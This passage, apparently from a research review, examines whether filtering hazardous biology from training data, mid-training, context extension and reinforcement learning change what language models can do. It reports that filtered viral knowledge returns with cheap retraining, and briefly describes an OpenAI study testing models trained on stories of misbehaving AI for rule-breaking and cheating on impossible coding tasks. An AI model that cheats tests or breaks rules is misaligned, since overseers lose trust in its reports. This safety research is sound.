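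Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how much ability would return after training the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 of the excluded genomes. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which amounts to the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so a model that knew nothing would score 4. The original model scored 3.84 on these genomes, barely better than guessing. After the extra training, it scored 2.16 on the same genomes but only 3.55 on 12 others held back from training. A control version trained on viruses that infect bacteria scored 3.73 on those 12, and the difference between the two versions wasn't statistically significant.

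The team also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 evade antibodies. No version's training data included that virus. The team measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen mutation that isn't one. The original and control versions did no better than chance (0.5), the retrained version reached 0.59, and an existing tool built for the purpose reached 0.8. Restoring the data therefore restored only a little of this ability. The team had to shorten the model's context and didn't test whether it could generate sequences, so other abilities may have returned more fully.

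Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) got a larger recovery on a related task in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They compared the model's ranking of mutations with the measured ranking in 16 laboratory datasets on how mutations affect viral proteins. Further training raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model with no viral filter. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes from both studies that excluding data slows or deters misuse of open models but doesn't block it.

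Neither team had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so neither could tell how much ability the exclusion had removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made that comparison for proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained models of the ESM-2 design at five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens.

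The table shows how removing all viral proteins affected results on two tests. Mutation prediction is scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements, and contact prediction by the percentage of correct guesses about which distant parts of a protein touch. The last column gives the compute that restored the ability to predict viral sequences in models whose filter had also removed close non-viral relatives. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations.

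| Parameters | Change in viral mutation prediction | Change in viral contact prediction | ExaFLOP to restore sequence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | No significant change | No material drop | Under 0.04 |
| 35 million | No significant change | No material drop | Under 0.04 |
| 150 million | No significant change | −1.58 points | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | −0.068 | −1.70 points | 4.1–4.6 |
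| 3 billion | −0.124 | −2.80 points | 14–24 |

Filtering reduced larger models' performance on viral proteins more, and restoring it cost more. Even at 3 billion parameters, restoration took less than $80 of computing time, at most about 0.4% of the pretraining compute. Filtering hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins, and contact prediction for them improved slightly in the two largest models.

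The effect was very uneven across viral families, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost sequence prediction in the 3-billion-parameter model. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation prediction had got worse, and several other families showed almost no change. A filter can't remove much ability in a family that the unfiltered model never learned well. The team trained only one model of each kind, so chance could account for some of the differences between sizes.

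The two studies of model size disagree on whether larger models need relatively more or less retraining to regain what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Some protein models had also lost more than others, so they had more to relearn.

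### Could a larger model fill the gap?

People worked out today's hazardous science from other science, so a capable enough model might do the same. If so, removing the dangerous documents from the corpus would only delay the ability until models were large enough to work out the knowledge without them.

Filtering took away more from larger models in all three studies that varied model size, which seems to count against this. But the gap can widen even when the filtered models improve. In the protein experiment, it grew because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, viral mutation prediction rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models got 36% of the improvement without being trained on any protein labelled as viral, although the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). Because the labels are so clean, documents that slipped through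 the filter are an unlikely explanation. Some of the ability must have come from other proteins, including non-viral relatives that this version of the filter left in.

Training on labelled examples restored even more performance. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory data for non-viral proteins only, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

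Wei and colleagues found signs of such knowledge inside Evo 2. They fitted a linear formula to the filtered model's internal activity, and it predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as a model trained without the filter. Fitting the formula required several thousand labelled viral mutations, so some of the information came from outside the model. Still, a linear formula can only pick out patterns that the model already represents, and Evo 2 must have learned these from the organisms that stayed in its corpus.

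How well a model can learn withheld material from related data depends on how closely related the data is. When Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 on all but one species in a group of closely related viruses, it took at most 50 steps to predict the missing species as well as it predicted ordinary harmless DNA. When they withheld a whole genus, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on it by only about 20% in one family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. A small test by Roland and colleagues found something similar in language. A model that had seen no children's stories about deadlines predicted them as well as the unfiltered model had after 65% of its training. Stories about deadlines are mostly like other stories. If hazardous biology is mostly like other biology, a model will still be able to learn much of it after narrow filtering, which could explain why Anthropic's narrow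 filters had so little effect.

Scale also makes filtering errors more serious. Suppose a filter catches 98% of the target documents in a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V4 and 60 times the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. If hazardous text makes up the same share of both corpora, the 2% that the filter misses is 1.2 times as much hazardous text as the small unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on. Larger models also learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become more effective up to some model size and then less effective, as models become able to learn a subject from the few samples left. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters to test this.

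A constant slowdown would also be less protective than it sounds. If document filtering slowed learning 30-fold, a filtered model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would know the removed subject about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than ten times the compute of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. The slowdown grew with size in the experiments, so it might be much larger at 10²⁵ FLOP, but nobody has published a measurement near that scale.

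These experiments also stop well before the end of a modern training pipeline. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no instruction training, and none of the filtered language models went through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning might make such models better at reasoning from the facts they still have. A developer could also accidentally restore the filtered knowledge by training on the outputs of a teacher model whose own data was not filtered.

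### Do the tests measure practical help?

The evidence that hazardous knowledge comes from the pretraining corpus is mostly from knowledge tests, and one of the failed experiments in *Deep Ignorance* shows how these can mislead. The researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and mixed the results into the annealing data, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further. Instead, training on the false papers often raised the scores of models pretrained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. A gain of a few points on such a test may therefore reflect no new knowledge of biology.

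A model can also know the facts and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory, who may need help with planning, techniques that papers seldom spell out, or troubleshooting failed experiments. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge and leaves most of this out. Conversely, the open-book result shows that a filtered model can fail the test and still give useful answers when given the right paper. Medicine, which Rathi and Radford used, is a good stand-in for a large body of specialist facts but was never meant to measure danger.

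The scores of biological models are even harder to interpret. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects a change in sequence prediction or mutation ranking with the ability to cause harm. Black and colleagues point out that averages may be the wrong thing to measure, because someone trying to cause harm can tolerate many failures. A model that usually produces nonsense but occasionally produces a workable design could be more dangerous than one with better average predictions.

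Frontier models are starting to reach the top of knowledge tests. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the service's biological content filters switched off. The model scored higher than every human expert on questions about expert biology and biosecurity. SecureBio also found its performance on agentic tasks strong, but the evidence there was less conclusive. None of the filtering experiments tested a filtered model on agentic tasks, so they show that removing documents removes factual knowledge, but not how much it reduces the practical help a model can give.

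## What do mid-training and long-context extension add?

What a model learns from a document also depends on when in training it sees the document. Olmo 3's mid-training used under 2% as many tokens as its pretraining, yet the model's mathematics score rose by 21 points during that stage. A similarly small stage might therefore produce a large gain in a hazardous subject.

### Why late data can have a large effect

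Part of the explanation is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a high rate, the weights keep overshooting in directions that depend on the most recent examples. When the developer lowers the rate, this noise shrinks and the loss drops quickly. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes the common warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate rises, stays constant for most of training and then falls to zero. The loss stays higher than under other schedules until the rate falls, and then it catches up.

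The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tested whether good data helps more during that drop in the learning rate. The developers raised the share of curated data over the last 10% of training. With warmup-stable-decay, this gave the best score of their four runs. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly throughout training, the same change made the score slightly worse. They suspect the rate was already too low for the model to adapt to the new data.

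A falling learning rate can therefore waste late data as well as help the model settle. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) gave small models a fixed budget of mathematical text and varied when they saw it. Spreading the mathematics among ordinary web text beat saving it for the end when the rate fell throughout this phase, but saving it for the end was best when the rate stayed constant. In all 19 comparisons of when to start lowering the rate, it was best to keep it high until the last 10% to 40% of the mathematical data.

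The very end of training may not be the best time to use special data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation for why Meta's largest Llama 3 model gained nothing on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from late training on the benchmark's own training problems.

A source's share of the training mixture matters too. One of Olmo 3's sources, CraneMath, consists of 5.6 billion tokens of mathematical web pages rewritten by a Qwen model. It would have made up 0.1% of the pretraining mixture, but it was 5.6% of the mid-training mixture. Ettinger and colleagues tested sources like this in short runs, typically mixing 5 billion tokens of the source with 5 billion of web text. After the CraneMath run, the model scored 18.5 points higher than the starting checkpoint on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 27.4 points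 higher on GSM8K. The web text and the extra training may account for some of these gains.

Mid-training data also tends to resemble the tasks that come later, sometimes by design. For example, the Olmo team generated 100 new mid-training problems similar to each of the 7,500 in MATH's training set. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, measured how much this resemblance matters. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on web text, introduced one of five specialised mixes partway through, and then fine-tuned every model identically. In the largest model, the code mix cut the loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888. The other four mixes (mathematics, instructions, general knowledge and better web text) changed it by no more than 0.001.

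Liu and colleagues also found that using a higher proportion of code didn't make up for introducing it late. A mix with 80% code worked best if it began early, but did much worse than a mix with 10% code if it began after 105 billion of the 128 billion training tokens. They suggest that the model had become less able to adapt, but the learning rate had also fallen by then, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

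### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

The mid-training mixture can also determine how well later RL works. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) applied the same RL to 3-billion-parameter base models from the Qwen and Llama families. The Qwen model improved on a wide range of mathematics tests. The Llama model gained little and got worse on GSM8K. It had started giving an answer immediately and then repeating itself until it reached the length limit.

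Wang and colleagues then mid-trained the Llama model for 20 billion tokens on different mathematical corpora and repeated the RL. The gains were large after mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a corpus of cleaned-up web pages. They were marginal after mid-training on FineMath-4plus, and the repetition came back. The two models had scored almost the same before RL. In a longer run, checkpoints after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens also performed about equally well before RL, but the later one did better afterward.

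Worked examples of long reasoning also helped, but they made RL less stable. Adding about 1% of ordinary instructions and conversations to mixtures with worked examples improved results further, but RL remained unstable.

The final recipe used 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, at a constant learning rate, followed by 20 billion at a falling rate. For the second part, the team trained three versions, with long worked reasoning, short worked reasoning or both. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.4% to 22.4% in the first part, and to between 25.8% and 31.4% in the second. The long-reasoning version had the lowest average of the three on the paper's four core tests before RL, but it did best after RL and roughly matched the Qwen model.

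This is good evidence that a mid-training mixture can change what RL achieves, because the starting model and the RL stayed the same. The match with Qwen is less certain, because Wang and colleagues show it only as curves and a related Qwen model had probably seen the MATH-500 problems during training. The long worked reasoning came from DeepSeek's R1 model, so this version of mid-training was partly distillation.

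### Putting reasoning into ordinary text

Most web pages state conclusions without the thinking behind them. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to insert reasoning steps into web and mathematical text, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. They then used RL during mid-training. Given the start of a passage, the model generated reasoning and predicted how the passage continued. It received a reward when gpt-oss-120b judged that the prediction matched the original well enough. Finally, they trained every version of the model with the same RL on mathematics problems.

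The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Mid-training | Tokens | Before final RL | After final RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Unmodified text | 10.5 billion | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with inserted reasoning | 10.5 billion | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Text with inserted reasoning, then RL on text | 11 billion | 33.9% | 38.4% |

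With the full method, the model had most of its final ability before post-training began, and the last stage of RL added only 4.5 points. A developer who looked for new abilities only during post-training would have missed most of the change.

However, the starting scores are probably too low. Before this training, the Llama model scored 1.2% on GSM8K in these tests, while a closely related model scored 55.1% in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the prompt included eight worked examples. Much of the early gain may therefore be ability the model already had but didn't show in the first tests. This can't explain all of the improvement, because the full method reached 79% on GSM8K. The method did little for Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model. Training on the inserted reasoning lowered its scores, and the RL on text then raised them only to about where they started.

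### Do the effects last through reinforcement learning?

The mathematical gains in both studies lasted through RL that rewarded mathematics, but an effect that later training doesn't reward may fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether effects on behaviour last. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well and a second on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy got neither set. The documents, about 340 million tokens, came from the *Alignment Pretraining* study. All three copies then went through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

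After RL, the copies still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour mostly acted alike. Both did at least as well as the third copy, and on one test the "bad" copy did better than the "good" one. On agent tasks, which included tests for rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding problems, the copies' averages didn't differ significantly.

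This experiment measured what a model tends to do and provides little evidence about what it can do. The three copies did equally well on science questions and competitive programming. A dangerous skill might last longer than a tendency if later RL rewards something that depends on it. For example, RL on programming would reward much of the skill needed to find flaws in software. OpenAI's dataset was also small. Its 340 million tokens were less than a five-hundredth of the text in the OctoThinker recipe, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not have been enough.

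### Could mid-training add a hazardous skill?

In principle, a developer could make a model more dangerous by mid-training it on concentrated science or code data, without a new pretraining run. So could anyone else with a base model's weights and enough computing power. By the usual rule of thumb, the OctoThinker recipe took about 10²² FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter model, roughly a hundredth of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3.

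The mid-training studies described here tested mathematics, ordinary programming, general science and behaviour, but none measured a hazardous skill. *Deep Ignorance* provides the closest direct evidence. It retrained the filtered models on biology papers, which was in effect a small mid-training run on a hazardous subject. However, this tests how models learn knowledge that their developers deliberately withheld, whereas an ordinary model already has some of that knowledge. A direct test would take one unfiltered checkpoint, run mid-training with and without the sensitive material, apply the same RL to both versions and compare them on a hazardous task.

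The indirect evidence is stronger for cyber skill than for biology. Liu and colleagues found the largest gains for code and mathematics, which look least like general web text. None of their five mixes improved performance on science questions, and the code and mathematics mixes slightly reduced it. But they didn't test a mix of scientific papers, so training on concentrated biology text could still produce a gain.

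Adding a skill late can also damage other abilities. Pretraining usually ends at a low learning rate, and developers have to raise it again for the model to learn much from new data. When Singhal and colleagues ran mid-training on one of NVIDIA's models at a learning rate of 0.00001, its MATH-500 score barely changed, but the gains after fine-tuning were smaller than at higher rates. At 0.00005, the score fell from 79.7 to 61.7, even though a fifth of the data repeated material from pretraining. Someone who wanted a model for a single harmful purpose might not care about that loss.

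### How developers extend the context

Long-context extension usually has two steps. In the first, the developer changes how the model represents position. As a language model reads, it compares each token with earlier ones, and it needs to know how far apart they are. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each token's internal representation by an angle that grows with the token's position. For tokens at positions *m* and *n*, the angles of pair *i* differ by

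(m − n) × b^(−2i/d),

where *d* is the number of values being rotated and *b* is a constant called the base. Pairs with a small *i* turn quickly and distinguish neighbouring words. Pairs with a large *i* turn slowly and keep track of long distances. In inputs longer than any the model trained on, the slow pairs reach angles it has never met.

One remedy is to raise *b*, which slows the rotation. Another is YaRN, the method used for Olmo 3. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that YaRN leaves the fast pairs alone and slows the slow ones further to cover the new length. When the context grows from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, a slow pair can turn at an eighth of its old speed, so that it reaches the same angle at token 65,536 as it used to at token 8,192. *Olmo Hybrid* also tested removing the rotation altogether during this stage. That version scored 85.0 at about 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding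 and tracking information in long inputs, while YaRN scored 76.9.

In the second step, the developer trains the model on long documents to teach it to use the new distances. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* finds that long sequences usually make up 25% to 30% of the mixture. This step may not need much data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes essentially no improvement beyond about 30 billion tokens for Mellum2, a coding model. When its developers added Olmo 3's mixture of long documents to their own, RULER scores fell by 2 to 3 points, and the other mixtures they tried all gave similar results. If the stage were mainly adding knowledge, the choice of documents would probably have mattered more.

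Mid-training and long-context extension overlap in practice. Singhal and colleagues ran their mid-training on sequences of 256,000 tokens, and this alone gave the model much of its long-context ability. After a normal long-context stage, it scored 79.7 on RULER at that length, compared with 76.6 for a model that skipped mid-training.

### What a longer context adds

A longer context lets a model work with more information at once, including information it didn't learn in training. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 8,192 tokens hold a 6,000-word scientific paper, and 65,536 hold a short book. A model with a long context can read a technical manual, or read a medium-sized software project and find a flaw that depends on two distant files. An agent that produces 1,000 tokens of commands and output per step would fill an 8,192-token context in about eight steps.

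Long-context extension could weaken data filtering, because filtered models can still use information in the prompt. With a longer context, a user could supply whole papers or several textbook chapters, although nobody has tested how well filtered models would use them.

Context length can also affect reasoning on short questions, because a reasoning model has to keep track of its own long answer. In *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and an 8,000-token context and multiplied its RoPE base by various factors, without training it on any long documents. They then fine-tuned each version on the same examples of mathematical reasoning. A factor of 16 worked best. The score for finding a sentence hidden in 32,000 tokens of text rose from 0 to 77, and average accuracy on MATH-500 after fine-tuning rose from 54.8% to 59.4%.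 Both scores were lower with a factor of 64 than with 16. In separate runs with science and programming examples, the factor of 16 raised GPQA from 37.3% to 41.9% and a programming test from 25.3% to 32.3%.

Since all the versions had the same training data, new knowledge can't explain the differences. Some of the gain may come from having enough context length, because the unmodified model's answers averaged about 12,000 tokens, more than it could handle reliably. Before fine-tuning, however, the change had lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 24.4% to 17.3%. Olmo 3's mathematics score also fell during its context extension, and a developer who tested only at that point might wrongly conclude that the stage had made the model less capable.

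The evidence for agents is more limited. In Singhal and colleagues' tests on difficult software tasks, 4.1% of attempts failed because the agent filled its 256,000-token context. After mid-training on 500 billion tokens of software data and agent records, that share fell to 0.6%. Both versions of the model had already gone through context extension to a million tokens, so the improvement came from using the space better, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the extension helped.

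## Can reinforcement learning teach what the base model could not do?

Researchers disagree about how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning (RL). Some think RL only makes a model more likely to produce answers that it already produced occasionally. If so, testers could find a dangerous capability before post-training by sampling the base model enough times. Others have used RL to train models to solve problems that the base model failed in every attempt. In such cases, testing the base model could miss a dangerous capability that appears only after RL.

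The evidence comes from mathematics, programming and invented games. None of the studies tested a hazardous skill.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Many of these experiments use GRPO, the family of algorithms behind Olmo 3's RL, which compares each attempt's reward with the mean for a group of N attempts at the same problem. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), instead trains a second network to predict how much reward the model should expect. The usual form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that Olmo 3's version leaves out:

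A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − mean(r₁, …, r_N)) / std(r₁, …, r_N).

Training then moves the weights in the direction Σ A*ᵢ* ∇ log π(y*ᵢ* | x), where π(y*ᵢ* | x) is the probability that the model gives attempt y*ᵢ* on problem x.

If one of 16 attempts in a group succeeds and earns a reward of 1, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

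If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes both successes and failures is almost 100% when p is 50%, 15% when p is 1% and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. With pass/fail rewards, GRPO gets a reward signal only from these mixed groups, so it gets the least information from the problems that the model is furthest from solving.

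### Evidence that RL stays within the base model's reach

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a best-paper runner-up at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is the best-known case that RL adds no new reasoning ability. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL, giving them up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They used six mathematics benchmarks and ran similar tests on programming and on problems with images.

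The RL-trained models did better than the base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did.

The gap also grew during training. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same source. The table shows the results.

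| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end, the model was four times as likely to solve a training problem on its first attempt, but the share it could solve at all had fallen slightly.

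A model could get some answers right by luck over hundreds of attempts, so the team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had solved 25 GSM8K problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them, at least one attempt used correct reasoning. Programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The RL-trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and the base model solved those 19 and four others. The base model also gave high probability to the RL-trained model's answers on the two problems the team checked.

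Yue and colleagues suggest that the model's pretrained habits both make RL possible and limit it. There are far too many possible sequences of words to search at random, so the model finds rewards only by starting from what it already tends to write. Attempts that stray far from those habits are mostly nonsense, and training discourages them. The researchers think that better exploration, or training agents that get feedback over many steps, might change this.

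*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a smaller example. RL had fixed 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. When the base model instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But 23.5% of its single attempts at these problems succeeded, so successes were not rare, and the result is weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves. The researchers also continued an RL run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

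Distillation did widen the set of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. It solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given, so a model of that size can learn more than RL had taught it. However, DeepSeek had trained R1 itself with RL. The comparison shows that a model can learn new reasoning from R1, but not how R1 acquired that reasoning.

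The results may also depend on how much there was left to learn. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter base model already solved 96.2% of the problems in 256 attempts, which left RL almost no room to improve. The training problems in the table left more room, since the base model never solved a third of them. But the run used groups of only 8 attempts and went through the problems about 29 times. If the base model solved a problem once in 256 attempts, about 3% of groups would contain a success, so the whole run would produce less than one successful group for that problem on average. Groups of 32 slightly improved results at high k, but not to the base model's level. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would eventually surpass the base model.

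### Solving problems the base model never solved

*ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, trained a model for longer on less familiar tasks. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), this training let the model solve more problems in areas where the base model had done poorly, particularly puzzles with two-dimensional shapes made of letters. But ProRL's training data was a large mixture, so it is hard to tell why the model improved.

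Sun and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner experiment based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They created a small programming language from the game and wrote new puzzles in it, so no model could have seen a solution in training. One family of puzzles requires a program that accepts every tape containing a given sequence of colours. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

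Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases each program passed. Performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with hardly any programs fully correct. From there, they switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the model learned to solve the whole family of problems.

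The puzzle results are the strongest evidence that RL can teach something new, because the language was unfamiliar, the tests were hard to pass by luck, and nobody showed the model a worked solution. But partial credit gave the model more information than a simple pass or fail would have, and the skill was narrow, because the training and test puzzles came from the same family. In separate tasks that involved writing programs to simulate bouncing balls, RL-trained models handled harder versions and combinations of skills they had learned separately, but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

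Even here, the base model's chance of success may not have been zero. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its average success rate is about one in 4,300. A tester would still have found no sign of the ability in the base model and very little during most of the RL run.

### The edge of competence

Yue and colleagues and Sun and colleagues could both be right if they tested problems of different difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues argue from experiments with 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic word problems. They pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The base models could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations in 128 attempts, but almost never those with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained copies of the same model with RL on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

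Zhang and colleagues found that RL improved only pass@1 on problems that pretraining had already covered. When the RL problems had 11 to 14 operations, which they call the edge of competence, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points on problems harder than those in pretraining. It also rose on problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any the model had trained on. When the RL problems had 17 to 20 operations, the reward stayed flat because the model succeeded too rarely to learn. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every step of the working was also correct, so lucky guesses don't explain the gains.

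RL also needed relevant examples in the pretraining data. It could extend the skill to a second kind of story when simple examples of that story made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not at 0.1%. When the examples covered the full range of difficulty, however, 0.1% was enough, and the skill transferred substantially even if the RL problems contained none of the second kind of story.

The RL data mattered as well. When simple examples made up 1% of pretraining, RL transferred little of the skill if the second story made up 1% or less of the RL problems. When that share was 10%, pass@128 on the second story rose by more than 76 points. A capability could therefore be missing after RL because either stage had too little relevant data, and adding more of it to the other stage wouldn't necessarily help.

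RL can also add less when the base model is better prepared. In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of the harder problems within its range. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, RL gave the largest gain, more than 22 points of pass@128, when the harder problems made up 20% of the pretraining data. When they made up a larger share, the base model was already better and RL added less.

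The team also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between RL and mid-training on problems at the edge of the model's competence. Combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. But with larger budgets, RL alone reached the highest pass@128 on those problems, while a mixture with 80% of the compute in RL gave the best pass@1. Mid-training may reduce how many early RL attempts fail, which matters less if the budget allows for many attempts.

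These results explain much of the disagreement. Standard mathematics benchmarks mostly test material that pretraining covers well, whereas the Manufactoria puzzles were new. Partial credit let the model begin to solve them. The explanation is less certain for large models, because nobody knows exactly what their pretraining covered or where their edge of competence lies.

### How many successes does RL need?

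In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a successful action can be before RL fails to learn it. They trained tiny language models from scratch on 9 million simple text games. In one kind of game, a key usually opens a chest but fails by chance a fifth of the time. In a few of these games, the lock has changed and only a second tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key fails twice, the second tool is more likely to open the chest.

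The researchers controlled how often the training games showed this switch, and so how often the model tried it before RL. When the switch appeared in 1 in 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 RL runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs did. RL reduced those models' already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

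Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch on all nine test rules (pairings such as chest and key), 138 on none, and only 19 on some. In one successful run, the model never tried the switch on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit from the other rules.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would succeed by counting the groups expected to contain at least one success with the rare action. If a run has G groups of N attempts, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number is

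D = G × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ).

They estimated p from the base model before RL began and fitted a curve to the results of 400 runs:

chance of learning = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D)).

The chance of learning the action was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. The next table applies the two formulas to a run with 6,400 groups of 16, or 102,400 attempts, assuming p is the same for every problem. The last column shows the chance that a tester would see no success in 128 attempts at one problem.

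| Base model's chance per attempt (p) | Expected successful groups | Chance that RL learns the action | Chance that 128 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10% | 98.7% |
| 0.0003 | 31 | 42% | 96% |
| 0.001 | 102 | 97% | 88% |

A model will probably learn nothing from a training run if p, its initial chance of success per attempt, is one in 10,000, but it will almost certainly learn if p is one in 1,000. A test with 128 attempts would usually produce no successes at either rate.

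The number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of successful attempts. A second success in the same group adds little, because the group already favours the rare action. With the same total attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned when groups had 4 or 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 when they had 256. The larger groups covered only 400 problems. If the lock had changed in about 5% of them, only about 20 groups could have rewarded the switch. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 10.

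Actions that RL seemed unable to discover were often just too rare to find with the amount of training used. Among models that saw the switch in one of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times more RL. Extra compute was more effective in a single long run, which succeeded for 9 of 10 models, than when divided among eight runs from the base model, which produced at least one success for 3 of 10.

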